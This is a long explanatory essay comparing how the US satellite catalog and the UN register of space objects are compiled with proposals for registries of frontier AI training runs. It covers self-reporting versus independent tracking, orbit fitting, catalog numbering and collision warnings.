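# What Satellite Tracking Can Teach Registries of Frontier AI Training Runs

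## What are a satellite catalog and a training-run registry, and why compare them?

A satellite catalog lists objects orbiting the Earth, with an identity and a path for each. Observers compile it, mostly by tracking the objects with radars and telescopes. A registry of frontier AI training runs would list the largest computations that companies run to produce AI models, and the companies would supply the information. The US military's orbital records go back to 1957. Governments have only recently begun to register the developers of the most powerful AI models, and a registry of the runs themselves is still mainly an idea.

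Satellite catalogs and training-run registries respond to the same problem. A few powerful actors do something expensive and partly secret that can hurt people who had no part in it. A dead satellite can smash into a working one that belongs to somebody else, and an AI model can help its users break into computer networks or design a pathogen far from the company that trained it. The people at risk, or their governments, want to know what exists and whose it is, because without some idea of this they can do little about either danger.

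### Orbits and training runs

An orbit is the path an object follows around the Earth under gravity. Four numbers roughly describe it: how long one circuit takes, how far the path tilts from the equator, and the heights of its highest and lowest points (the apogee and perigee). Space situational awareness, or SSA, means knowing what is in orbit, where it is and where it is going. According to a fact sheet from the Secure World Foundation (2024), a nonprofit concerned with the sustainable use of space, the United States keeps the most complete catalog, though it has gaps.

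US Space Command, the military command responsible for that catalog, lists only objects of known origin that its sensors have tracked reliably. According to the command's *Space-Track.org Demonstration*, each entry gives a catalog number, a name, the type of object, the country, the launch date and site, the orbit and a general size. The catalog has more than 59,000 entries, which cover working and dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments. Many of these objects have since fallen out of orbit. The command updates the catalog every day, and anyone with a free account can read it on the command's website, Space-Track.

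On the AI side, the basic unit is the training run. A modern AI model contains billions or trillions of numerical parameters. During a training run, the developer feeds the model a great deal of data while specialized chips adjust these parameters step by step. The size of the run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would then correspond to the chips' performance, in operations per second.

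A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first, at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies that train models above such a threshold are called frontier developers, although some laws add a revenue test. Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and because more compute generally produces a more capable model. That link is loose because better algorithms can produce equally capable models with less compute, so Pistillo and colleagues would use a threshold only to pick out models for closer review.

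### Two lists of the same satellites

The most important difference between these lists is who supplies the entries. Observers supply a catalog's entries, so a satellite gets listed whether or not its owner cooperates. A registry relies on owners or developers to report what they have. Both kinds of list have existed for space objects for more than sixty years, so we can compare how they perform on the same objects.

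The declared list belongs to the United Nations. In December 1961 the General Assembly called on states to report their launches, which the astronomer Jonathan McDowell describes as a way to calm fears that the Americans or the Soviets would put weapons in orbit. A treaty, the *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, opened for signature in 1975. It requires the "launching State", meaning a state that launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or the launch site, to keep a national registry and send the UN Secretary-General five things: the names of the launching states, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the four orbital numbers, and the object's general function. The treaty sets no deadline for filing beyond "as soon as practicable", and anyone may read the information filed.

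States have interpreted that phrase loosely. The United States filed its launches for May and June 2025 on 29 September, according to the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025). UN staff entered the data four days later, but the published document is dated 23 December. On 23 February 2026, the *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, kept by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), still listed this filing among 24 submissions in processing. By then the satellites launched at the start of May had been in orbit for almost ten months. Even so, the United States filed quickly by historical standards. The main study of compliance, *Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018), found that states usually register a satellite one to two years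 after launch, if they register it at all, and that about 140 registrations came ten years late or more.

The record is more complete than one might expect from a treaty that contains no penalties. In a 2018 study, Jakhu and colleagues counted 7,113 payloads (satellites, excluding the rockets that carried them) launched between 1957 and the end of 2014. By July 2017 states had registered 6,728 of them, or 94.6%. More recent figures are lower. UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) counts 19,928 registered objects out of about 21,750, roughly 91.5%, while the register's own web page gave about 85% in early 2026. A backlog of registrations may account for part of the difference between the study and the UN's figures, because the study stopped its count at 2014 to leave out satellites whose paperwork was merely slow, whereas the UN's figures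 include recent launches. The numbers therefore do not by themselves show a steep decline.

Jakhu and colleagues found the 385 payloads missing from the UN register by building a separate list from the US catalog, published information and astronomers' observations, then checking which satellites on it were absent from the UN's files. The register alone would not have been enough to identify these gaps. A registry of training runs would also have a compliance rate, but nobody could calculate it without a second list that did not depend on the same declarations.

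The study also sorted the missing satellites by probable cause, leaving aside those launched in 2014. Secrecy was a minor cause. Only 17 omissions appeared deliberate, including Soviet weapons tests and a rumoured American satellite. Another 71 were probably accidental. The United States forgot to register all its launches from September 2013, and the European Space Agency forgot two years of launches. A further 51 went unregistered because of disputes or confusion about who should file. France launched Protostar 1 in 2008 for the American subsidiary of a company based in Bermuda, and none of the three governments registered it. The same could happen to a training run that a company in one country pays for and a company in another hosts at a site in a third, unless the law clearly specifies who must file.

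Secrecy does show in what states write. A satellite's general function is the only item on the UN's form that could add to what the US catalog lists. The Secure World Foundation notes that tracking can establish what an object did but not why its owner did it, so a truthful declaration here would be valuable. Yet states abuse this item more than any other. The United States described a 2013 photographic reconnaissance satellite as a craft for practical uses "such as weather or communications", and it still does this. Its 2025 filing includes three previously unreported objects launched in November 2022, USA 546, 547 and 548, under the same function code as the Starlink internet satellites in that filing. There are exceptions, such as France, which openly registered its electronic listening satellites. But in interviews for UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023),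 UN staff found that some states regard military satellites as "deniable" and see no need to register them.

Nobody at the UN corrects such entries. Staff check that a filing came through a proper diplomatic channel, falls under the right legal mechanism and has no technical faults in its data, but they have no authority to ask whether it is true. The register also depends on the catalog for some of its basic content. States generally take their satellites' international designators from Space-Track, and UNOOSA has used Space-Track data, alongside other official sources, to fill gaps in its online index. These additions appear in green type and square brackets to distinguish them from official filings. The treaty's drafters expected declarations to fail sometimes. If a state suffers damage from an object it cannot identify using the register, Article VI obliges other parties, in particular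 those with tracking facilities, to help identify it.

### Where the idea of an AI registry came from

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) gave the idea of an AI registry its usual form in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They began by complaining that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose about these models. Even the companies could only guess at what their competitors were building.

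They proposed that governments set up national registries for models above a threshold of size and capability, near GPT-4's level or slightly above it. Developers would have to describe each such model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence, but would not have to hand over the model or the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would ask their suppliers for proof of registration. Registration would carry no other duties at first. It was meant to let officials see who was responsible for which model, help them enforce existing law such as export controls, and build some expertise inside government in case stricter rules such as licensing came later.

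The proposed registry would be secret, whereas anyone may read the UN's register, and secrecy gives developers less reason to be vague. But both rely on self-reporting. The proposal is meant to address governments' dependence on disclosure by companies, yet it depends on such disclosure too. Making disclosure compulsory and penalizing deception is a real improvement, but an official who receives a false description still has nothing to check it against. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a registry would help expose developers who evade it, since honest developers would comply and the others would stand out. That works for a model on sale, because some customer will eventually ask for the registration. It does not obviously work for a model that a company uses only internally, or for a training run still in progress.

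*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller design, with Hadfield among its authors and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. It points to the registers that governments already keep of drugs, chemicals and nuclear materials, and asks for similar insight into AI. Developers would report training compute, among other things, before they deploy a model to the public, and would review their entries twice a year. Because this registry covers models, developers could file well after training had ended. A registry of training runs would need an entry earlier, perhaps before training starts. Others doubt that models or training runs are the right unit to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models. In some places, governments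 still require little. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 memo in favour of compulsory vetting, objects that American laboratories can leave the present voluntary scheme whenever they like.

### When a feature of the catalog carries over

The US satellite catalog is public, up to date and nearly comprehensive, but a registry of AI training runs should borrow its features only where the conditions that make them work in orbit also hold for training runs. For example, the catalog can be updated daily because sensors repeatedly observe the satellites, whatever their owners do. Without an equivalent to those sensors, a registry with daily updates would depend on developers to file a report every day. No published study seems to have worked through this comparison, and the four conditions that follow are inferences from how the space systems operate.

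Most of the other conditions depend on independent observation. The United States, Russia, China, several European countries and private companies all track objects in orbit. Even amateurs routinely follow classified satellites with telescopes and binoculars, according to the Secure World Foundation. No single government can therefore control what everyone else knows. The equivalent for training runs would be someone other than the developer who can detect a large run while it is happening and estimate its size.

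Satellites also move predictably. A satellite that is not firing its engines moves under gravity and a little air resistance, so a measurement made today gives a fair idea of where it will be tomorrow. A catalog needs this predictability to warn of close approaches rather than only record them. AI has a partial counterpart in scaling laws, the statistical regularities that relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it. But performance also makes what Pistillo and colleagues call "occasional surprising leaps", and predicting general performance is not the same as predicting harm.

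Rivals in space cooperate because they share a hazard. Fragments from a collision threaten every satellite that crosses their path, including those of whoever caused it, so the US military sends free warnings to all operators. It is less clear that AI developers are similarly exposed to each other's failures. If somebody uses a model to make a weapon, the victims may have no connection with any developer, and a competitor may even gain from the scandal.

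Finally, those who report should get something back. An operator who fills in the military's registration form gains access to collision warnings for its satellites. If it also supplies an ephemeris, a table of the satellite's predicted positions, US Space Command uses this to improve its estimate of the orbit, and the operator gets better warnings. A state gains much less by filing with the UN. Filing supports the state's legal jurisdiction over the object, but it also shows who may have to pay for any damage the object does. The benefit in the 2023 AI proposal is permission to sell, which is a strong incentive for a company with a product to launch but gives no reason to report a model that will never go on the market.

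## How is the satellite catalog built and kept current?

The 18th Space Defense Squadron, a Space Force unit at Vandenberg in California, does most of the work on the US catalog. It directs the US Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide collection of radars and telescopes, and calculates orbits from their measurements. The squadron has only about 115 permanent staff to track more than 47,000 objects, according to the U.S. Space Force's April 2024 fact sheet, *18th Space Defense Squadron*.

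### From a detection to an orbit

A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, which gives the distance to an object. Some radars can follow many objects at once, but the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so telescopes matter more for objects above about 5,000 km. Ground-based telescopes need a dark, clear sky. Most of the network's radars exist mainly to warn of missiles, according to the Secure World Foundation, and the network has historically had little or no coverage in the southern hemisphere. A satellite therefore spends much of the day out of view, and the squadron has to calculate where it is in the meantime.

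When an object crosses a radar's field of view, the radar records a short series of measurements, called a track. Software compares the track with the predicted positions of everything already in the catalog. If it matches one, the squadron uses the track to update that object's orbit. If it matches nothing, it is labeled an "uncorrelated track". It could come from a new satellite, a fragment of an old one, or a known satellite that has fired its engines.

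Analysts can learn little about an orbit from one short track, because many different orbits pass through nearly the same stretch of sky, so they have to find other tracks left by the same object. Miller's *Special Perturbations Uncorrelated Track Processing* (2007) describes an established method that groups tracks by orbital plane, the rate at which that plane swivels around the Earth, and the time one orbit takes. Tracks that match on all three probably come from the same object. Labit writes in *Navigating the Orbital Racetrack*, an article for the Space Force, that the work still takes a lot of manual effort and can be slow. Breakups make it much harder. When a Russian missile destroyed the satellite Cosmos 1408 in 2021, it left more than 1,700 trackable pieces. After a breakup, analysts trace the pieces' paths back to where it happened and look for the largest piece to identify the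 parent object.

Once the squadron has enough tracks, it can fit an orbit to them. The general method is to guess an orbit, calculate what each sensor should have measured if the guess were right, and adjust the guess until the calculated values are as close as possible to the measured ones. This usually means minimizing the sum of (measured − calculated)² / σ², where σ is the typical error of each measurement. Dividing by σ² gives more weight to precise sensors.

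The squadron publishes the result as an element set, a short set of numbers from which anyone can predict the object's approximate position. Six of them describe the orbit's size, elongation and tilt, the direction its plane faces, the position of its lowest point, and where the object was at a stated time. Another represents air resistance. A standard program called SGP4 uses these numbers to calculate the object's position at any later time. An ephemeris, which is a full table of positions, takes up far more space but, unlike an element set, can include planned manoeuvres.

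### From an orbit to an identity

Traditionally, a newly detected piece of debris must meet three criteria to enter the main catalog, according to Jonathan McDowell's *Analyst Objects* on Jonathan's Space Pages: it has stayed up for more than one full orbit, the squadron has followed it over many orbits, and somebody has identified the launch it came from. It then receives a permanent catalog number and an international designator, which encodes the launch.

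Objects that do not yet meet these criteria go on a separate list as "analyst objects", under temporary numbers. The military reported about 17,600 of them in February 2022 but released orbits for only a small share, and McDowell counted slightly under 700 that were clearly real, persistent objects. Analyst objects probably account for most of the difference between the 47,000 objects the squadron tracks and the smaller number in the public catalog. Some can be only partly identified. For example, one cloud of debris comes mainly from three Delta rocket stages that exploded in 1973, 1975 and 1977. A given fragment almost certainly belongs to one of them, but nobody can tell which.

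A registry of declared training runs would have no place for the equivalent, a large computation that someone has detected but no developer has reported. If outsiders ever become able to detect training runs, the registry will need a list of this kind too.

New satellites can be as hard to identify as debris, particularly when one rocket carries dozens of them. T.S. Kelso founded CelesTrak, a nonprofit website that republishes and checks the military's orbital data. In *Expert Talk*, Kelso (2025) looked at five SpaceX launches, each carrying 29 to 131 payloads, and found that the first public orbits appeared 9 to 29 days after launch. By then, an operator that could not find its satellite might have lost it for good. Kelso also counted 889 catalog entries that the squadron had apparently been unable to classify as either payloads or rocket bodies, of which 227 had already fallen out of orbit.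 Identification is much faster when the owner helps. The imaging company Planet sends CelesTrak its satellites' predicted positions every two hours, and Kelso says he can match the satellites to the military's tracks within minutes of the tracks' release.

An object's permanent number belongs to a series of measured orbits, and the link to a particular piece of hardware is an inference, as McDowell points out in *GCAT*, his catalog of space objects. Suppose three identical small satellites leave the same rocket and all fail immediately. The squadron has three orbits and three names, and not even the owner knows which name goes with which orbit. The US catalog then uses a placeholder such as "OBJECT C". McDowell assigns the names arbitrarily and flags them as uncertain, which at least keeps the totals for each country right. The squadron also sometimes swaps two objects' numbers after finding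 a mistake. The old element sets stay under the old numbers, so a careless user can end up with the history of a different satellite.

### Why predictions go out of date

The squadron re-estimates orbits at least once a day, and US Space Command puts the average at 50,000 new element sets daily. The squadron needs to update them this often because small errors grow. In low orbit, the main cause is drag from the thin upper atmosphere. Drag lowers a satellite, which makes it orbit faster, so the satellite arrives early if the forecast assumes too little drag.

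If a satellite about 530 km up, moving at 7.6 km per second, loses 10 metres more height each day than predicted, its height error grows in proportion to time. The satellite also gets ahead of its predicted position. This lead depends on the accumulated height error, so it grows with the square of time, reaching roughly 0.7 km after one day, 6 km after three and 35 km after a week. By then, a narrow-beam sensor aimed at the predicted position could miss the satellite.

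Drag is hard to forecast because it depends on solar activity, which heats the upper atmosphere and makes it expand, so a satellite at the same height meets denser air. Between 10 and 12 May 2024 the Earth had its largest geomagnetic storm in over twenty years. Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, found that forecasters had predicted the storm's strength and duration poorly, even one day ahead. They used the catalog itself to study the effects, since the denser air made the orbits of satellites throughout low orbit decay faster.

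Manoeuvres cause the worst errors. The squadron's orbit models include gravity and drag but not engine burns. If a satellite makes a series of small burns, the fitting procedure treats their effect as drag, and the result can look acceptable for a while. After a large burn, the satellite is no longer at its predicted position. The sensors may find it again some weeks later and record it as an unknown object, so it could be missing from one list and present on another.

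This happens even to the US government's own satellites. In December 2007 a CelesTrak user in Brazil noticed that the public element set placed a GPS satellite more than 20,000 km from its position in the GPS system's own almanac, which was correct. The GPS operators and the tracking center both belonged to the US Air Force, but the tracking center did not use the almanac, partly because it could not convert the data. In February 2025 Kelso found the same problem with two GPS satellites. The catalog had misplaced one by 2,785 km for 17 days and the other by 1,001 km for 20 days, although the GPS operators announce such manoeuvres publicly, days in advance. A registry could also contradict information the government had already published if nobody had the job of comparing its entries with other records.

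When an object re-enters the atmosphere, its entry stays in the catalog but the daily updates stop. For objects larger than a square metre, the squadron starts to issue predictions of the time and place of re-entry when it expects them to come down within four days. For smaller objects, it only confirms the re-entry afterwards.

### Combining tracking with operators' own data

An operator usually knows its own satellite's orbit better than the military does. SpaceX, for example, collects GPS measurements from its Starlink satellites, so it knows which satellite each measurement belongs to, and it includes planned manoeuvres in its predictions. CelesTrak fits ordinary element sets, which existing software can read, to operators' predicted orbits (ephemerides). By 2026, CelesTrak was producing these supplemental sets for 12,362 satellites, or 77% of the active satellites with public element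 sets, according to its *SupGP Statistics*.

US Space Command says it uses operators' ephemerides to improve its own orbits, but Kelso disputes this. He says the squadron uses the files to look for close approaches, not to maintain the catalog. Since 2008 he has urged the military to use operators' data, so he is hardly neutral, but his evidence is good. SpaceX uploads new predictions three times a day, yet of the 284 satellites whose public orbits differed from the operators' by more than 25 km in February 2025, 261 were Starlinks. This is hard to explain if the squadron was routinely using SpaceX's files. The command's account is undated, so its practice may have changed.

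These 284 cases were only about 3% of the satellites that Kelso could compare, and operators' data helps less for the rest. In *Limitations of Current Practices in Uncooperative Space Surveillance*, Constant, Bhattarai and Ziebart found that element sets made with operators' cooperation were only about 50% more accurate than those made without it. Operators also make mistakes. Kelso found one Starlink ephemeris in which a rapidly falling satellite suddenly gained height at the end, probably because of a software fault.

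Another option is to merge the two kinds of data. *Deep Operator and SSA Collaboration for Space Sustainability* (2024) describes how the company COMSPOC did this in a pilot project for the US Commerce Department. COMSPOC fed operators' data and its own telescope observations into a single orbit calculation. The resulting orbits all used the same format and physical assumptions, and each included an estimate of its uncertainty. Calculating the probability of a collision requires that estimate, which most operators could not supply themselves.

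The Commerce Department is also building a civil catalog for its new warning service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). The Office of Space Commerce's *Specifications on TraCSS Satellite Catalog (TraCSS Cat) Data Format* (2026) lists who supplies each item, any backup source, and who may change it. An operator can enter its satellite's size, with NASA and the military as backup sources. The military supplies the measured orbit, which the operator cannot edit. A registry of training runs could adopt this arrangement almost unchanged, so that users could see which entries came only from the developer.

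### Small objects and lost ones

US Space Command advises operators to build satellites at least 10 cm across, because this is the smallest size its network can track reliably. The limit exists partly because objects much smaller than a radar's wavelength return very weak echoes. The Space Fence, a radar in the Marshall Islands that began operating in March 2020, uses shorter wavelengths and can detect marble-sized objects in low orbit. But the Secure World Foundation notes that it cannot follow objects that small continuously, because it occupies a single site. The catalog's practical limit is therefore the smallest size that sensors can find repeatedly, which is larger than the smallest size one good radar can detect once.

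A compute threshold for AI also leaves out small training runs, but lawmakers choose where to set it. They could require developers to report smaller runs just by lowering the threshold, whereas tracking objects smaller than 10 cm would require buying better sensors.

The squadron also loses objects it has already catalogued. CelesTrak counts an object as lost when it should have public orbital data but none has appeared for 30 days. On 17 May 2026 it listed 33,562 objects in Earth orbit, of which 30,636 were tracked and 2,225 were lost. By 15 November, according to CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)* (2026), the total had grown to 35,211, while the number lost had fallen to 2,056. The table gives the November figures by type. The United States withholds the orbits of objects marked "restricted".

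| Type of object | Tracked | Restricted | Lost | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Active satellites | 16,890 | 477 | 55 | 17,422 |
| Dead satellites | 2,830 | 66 | 42 | 2,938 |
| Rocket bodies | 2,221 | 64 | 23 | 2,308 |
| Debris | 10,388 | 211 | 1,935 | 12,534 |
| Unknown | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| All objects | 32,337 | 818 | 2,056 | 35,211 |

About 15% of catalogued debris is lost, compared with 0.3% of active satellites, though the list of lost objects still included 55 working satellites. Debris is expected to be lost more often because fragments are small and often light for their size, so drag affects them strongly. After a gap in tracking, their predicted positions may be too inaccurate for a sensor to find them again.

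CelesTrak helps users by publishing this number. A lost object stays in the catalog, where anyone can see that its last known orbit is old. A registry of training runs could similarly show when each entry was last confirmed. Otherwise, an entry that a developer stopped updating a year ago would look like a current one.

### How the catalog ran out of numbers

Catalog numbers began with 1, for the rocket stage that carried Sputnik, and went up by one with each new object. The military distributes its element sets in a format that uses two lines of text for each object and leaves room for a five-digit catalog number. Kelso (2020) explains in *A New Way to Obtain GP Data (aka TLEs)* that the format's designers wanted to keep it as short as possible because people stored element sets on punch cards, sent them by fax, or read them out over the telephone.

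The Space Force had set aside the catalog numbers from 70000 to 99999 as temporary identifiers for objects it had not yet identified, according to Jonathan's Space Report (2026), McDowell's newsletter. The five-digit permanent numbers would therefore run out at 69999 instead of 99999. By 19 April 2026 the catalog had reached 68764, and CelesTrak's *NORAD GP Element Sets* (2026) estimated that the permanent numbers would run out around 20 July.

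It came on 11 July. The next object, a small Portuguese communications satellite called Saramago, received the number 100000. By mid-November the catalog had reached 101400.

Everybody had plenty of warning, because Kelso had been offering the data in newer formats, with room for nine digits, since May 2020. Yet the two main distributors adopted different solutions, according to AMSAT (2026), an association of radio amateurs who use satellites. CelesTrak supplies data on new objects only in the newer formats. Space-Track kept the old format by using a scheme called Alpha-5, which replaces the first two digits of a six-digit number with a letter, so that 101744 becomes A1744. McDowell calls this an "ugly" hack and warns against quoting A1744 as the satellite's real number.

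Kelso had rejected using letters in catalog numbers years earlier. A letter in the first position would raise the limit to 360,000 objects at best, and the military was already using nine-digit numbers internally for some temporary entries. Letters would not save programmers any work either, since software that expects a whole number in that position has to change anyway. Alpha-5 does require a smaller change, which helps because many users are slow to make any. On one day in August 2024, users' programs sent CelesTrak 42,082 requests for files it had deleted eight months earlier. Even the US government's new civil catalog still described the catalog number as a five-digit number in its January 2026 specification, six months before the change.

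Little changed in July for satellites launched earlier. The danger is that software nobody has updated may keep working perfectly for those satellites while leaving out new ones. Its users could easily miss the gap, because most of what they look up is still there.

A registry of training runs will never add 100,000 entries a year and probably won't reach that many in total, but the satellite catalog's designers presumably thought the same about their catalog in the 1960s. They let a file format limit the length of identifiers, and their successors reserved a block of numbers in the middle of the sequence for a different purpose. Neither choice saved much, and tens of thousands of users had to change their software as a result. A registry could avoid both mistakes with very little effort by using long identifiers that encode no other information, keeping temporary ones visibly separate, and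 never reusing an identifier.

Deciding what the identifier refers to would be harder. Satellites dock, separate and change owners, and McDowell records such events in their own file so that an object can keep one identity through all of them. Similarly, a developer can pause a training run and resume it later, or use one partly trained model as the starting point for several others. The registry would need rules for when such events require a new entry.

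### Other catalogs

Russia has a large network of radars and telescopes and a fairly comprehensive catalog. Russian scientists also organize ISON, an international network of telescopes, and the Vympel Corporation publishes ISON's catalog online. China has at least six large military radars that could track satellites and telescopes at seven locations, but few sensors outside its territory. Fifteen European Union member states pool their sensors, and the Secure World Foundation reported in 2024 that they planned to turn their shared database into a common catalog. LeoLabs, Slingshot Aerospace and other companies sell data from their own radars and telescopes, and SpaceX now has a tracking system called Stargaze.

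These catalogs disagree partly because their sensors are in different places and miss different objects. Their standards for inclusion also differ. An object needs a known launch to get a permanent number in the US catalog, while many entries in the Vympel catalog have no known origin. Two catalogs can also give different positions for the same object, because their orbits are fitted to different measurements taken at different times. The US also deliberately leaves the orbits of certain American and allied military satellites out of its catalog, which lists them with a cover name and a launch date. McDowell fills in these orbits from other evidence, usually with high confidence.

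People can disagree even when they start from the same tracking data. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) counted 35,163 catalogued objects in orbit on 26 November, within 50 of CelesTrak's total eleven days earlier. This agreement does little to confirm the total, because both counts rely heavily on the US catalog. But *Satellite statistics* listed 235 fewer rocket stages than CelesTrak (2,073 against 2,308) and about 150 more dead satellites. Eleven days of launches and re-entries cannot account for the gap in rocket stages, so the two sources must be classifying some of the same objects differently.

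CelesTrak publishes a list of the differences between its version of the catalog and the military's. Every half hour, it also compares the military's orbits with those it derives from operators' data and lists the largest disagreements first. The comparison takes about ten seconds, and Kelso says the tool took little more than a day to write. The tool found the GPS satellites that the squadron had lost.

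## How does a collision warning work, and how well?

A catalog of orbits doesn't prevent collisions by itself. In February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, ran into a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, although the US military was tracking both. The collision produced more than 2,000 trackable fragments in one of the most crowded parts of low orbit, according to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website. At the time, the military routinely sent warnings of close approaches only to US government operators.

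The Office of Space Commerce's *Let's Talk Space Traffic Coordination* (2024) describes the collision as a "wake-up call". The military extended its warnings to everyone who operates an active satellite, and it needed a format that all their computers could read. In *Conjunction Assessment Performance and Operational Comparisons*, Wolff, Ramos and colleagues compare the USSF's Mission Delta 2 with its civil successor, TraCSS. They report that the military introduced an interim format, then worked with an international standards committee on the conjunction data message (CDM). A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects, and the CDM is now the standard form of warning.

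### Finding the close approaches

The 19th Space Defense Squadron in Dahlgren, Virginia, took over the search for conjunctions in 2022. About every eight hours, the 18th Squadron sends it the latest measured positions and velocities. The 19th then calculates where each object will be over the next several days and looks for pairs that will come close. A catalog of 47,000 objects contains about 1.1 billion pairs.

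The software puts an imaginary box around a satellite and moves the box along the satellite's predicted path. If another object enters the box, the software generates a message. In low orbit the squadron looks five days ahead when it uses its own tracking data and seven days ahead when the operator has supplied an ephemeris. For much higher orbits it looks ten days ahead.

The squadron's computers were too weak to compare every object with every other in each run, so in low orbit the squadron does this only once a day. Objects in a conjunction with a collision probability above 1 in 10 million go on a "concern list", and the day's other three runs check only those objects against the rest. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that this carries some risk, because a conjunction that looked harmless in the full run could become dangerous later the same day. TraCSS rents cloud computers and does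 not have this limit. It screens all payloads every four hours.

The resulting message identifies the two objects and gives the time of closest approach, the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty in each object's position and the probability of a collision. Operators can add their satellite's size, whether it still works, whether it can manoeuvre, and how to reach them. One field records when the sensors last observed the object, which would help an operator judge how much to trust the prediction, but the military gives only an approximate time for security reasons.

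### The probability of a collision

A predicted miss of 200 m is comfortable if the error in the prediction is about 20 m, but worrying if the error is 500 m. Operators therefore rely mainly on the collision probability, which is calculated from both the miss distance and the error.

Two satellites in low orbit typically pass each other at several kilometres per second. During the brief encounter they move in almost straight lines, so whether they collide depends on how far apart they are at right angles to their relative motion. The standard method uses the plane perpendicular to that motion. It combines the uncertainties in both objects' positions into a single bell-shaped distribution on the plane, then calculates the probability of collision by adding up the part of the distribution that falls inside a circle. The circle's radius is the sum of the two objects' radii, because they touch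 if their centres come closer than that.

When the circle is small compared with the uncertainty, the distribution is almost constant across it. The sum is then simply the height of the distribution at that point multiplied by the circle's area, πR², which gives:

P ≈ R²/(2σxσy) · exp(−½(x²/σx² + y²/σy²))

Here P is the probability of a collision, R is the combined radius of the two objects, x and y are the predicted miss distances along the two axes of the plane, and σx and σy are the standard deviations of the combined position error along the same axes. The fraction in front shrinks as the uncertainty spreads over a larger area, and the exponential shrinks as the predicted miss grows relative to the uncertainty.

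Unless an operator supplies a satellite's real size, the military generally assumes a radius of 5 m for a payload, 3 m for a rocket body and 1 m for a piece of debris. Two payloads therefore have a combined radius R of 10 m. Suppose they are predicted to miss each other by 200 m along one axis and 0 m along the other, with the same uncertainty σ on both. The table compares the resulting collision probability with 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), a common threshold for taking action.

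| Uncertainty σ | Collision probability | Compared with the 10⁻⁴ threshold |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1,000 m | 5 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 20,000) | Half the threshold |
| 100 m | 7 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 1,500) | Seven times the threshold |
| 40 m | 1 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 9 million) | About a thousandth of the threshold |

Better tracking data can first trigger a warning and then cancel it, even though the predicted miss distance stays the same. When σ is 1,000 m, the other object could be almost anywhere in an area a few kilometres wide, so it probably isn't in the small circle where the two would collide. As tracking improves, the likely area shrinks but still includes the circle, which therefore holds a larger share of the probability. The collision probability passes the warning threshold when σ falls to about 690 m and peaks at roughly 9 in 10,000 when σ is 141 m. It drops below the threshold again when σ is less than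 about 65 m, because the circle is then well outside the area where the other object could plausibly be.

The initial figure of 1 in 20,000 is low mainly because nobody knows precisely where the objects are, so an operator would be wrong to find it reassuring. If the objects were on course to collide, better tracking would bring the predicted miss distance towards zero, and at σ = 40 m the probability would be about 3%. In practice, new measurements change both the predicted miss distance and the uncertainty, so the probability can rise and fall several times in the days before an approach.

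The default sizes matter too, because the probability depends on the square of R. Two cubes 10 cm across have a true combined radius of at most about 17 cm. If their operators haven't supplied that figure, the default of 10 m makes a collision look more than 3,000 times as likely as it is.

### What the operator does

The US military informs operators of possible collisions and leaves the decision to them. US Space Command says it "cannot provide advice" to operators or tell them what to do, but it does highlight the most serious cases. According to *Advancing Concepts for Global Coordination on SSA* (Borowitz, Pérez Hernández and colleagues, 2025), a conjunction in low orbit counts as an emergency if the collision probability is above 1 in 10,000, the predicted miss is under 1 km and the closest approach is less than three days away. TraCSS uses the same criteria but hasn't said what it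 expects operators to do when a conjunction meets them.

The European Union's tracking partnership, EU SST, goes a little further. For satellites in low orbit, it recommends a collision probability threshold of 5 in 10,000 within three days of the approach, above which it encourages operators to coordinate and manoeuvre. It also sends a chart of possible manoeuvres, but the chart relies on basic assumptions about what a satellite can do, so the operator still has to choose.

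Operators set their own thresholds. According to NASA, they often ask to be notified at collision probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, or even lower. SpaceX moves its Starlink satellites when the probability of a collision reaches 3 in 10 million. In the example above, SpaceX would have acted on the first estimate, when most operators would still have been waiting for better data.

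A registry of training runs would probably have less effect than collision warnings if all it did was inform developers. A satellite operator who ignores a warning may lose an expensive satellite, whereas most of the harm from an AI model could fall on people other than its developer.

If the operator decides to move the satellite, a small burn is usually enough, provided it comes early. In a near-circular orbit, changing a satellite's speed along its direction of travel shifts its position by about three times the speed change multiplied by the time elapsed. A burn of 1 cm per second therefore moves the satellite about 2.6 km along its path after a day, but only about 540 m after five hours. This is one reason operators want warnings early, even though early warnings are less accurate.

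The new path might bring the satellite close to another object, so the operator submits it for screening before the burn. TraCSS can usually return results for a handful of satellites within minutes. EU SST's *Two recent examples of operational coordination in space* describes how EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite agency, planned a second manoeuvre that risked a close approach to a fragment of the satellite Cosmos 249. EU SST helped redesign the manoeuvre.

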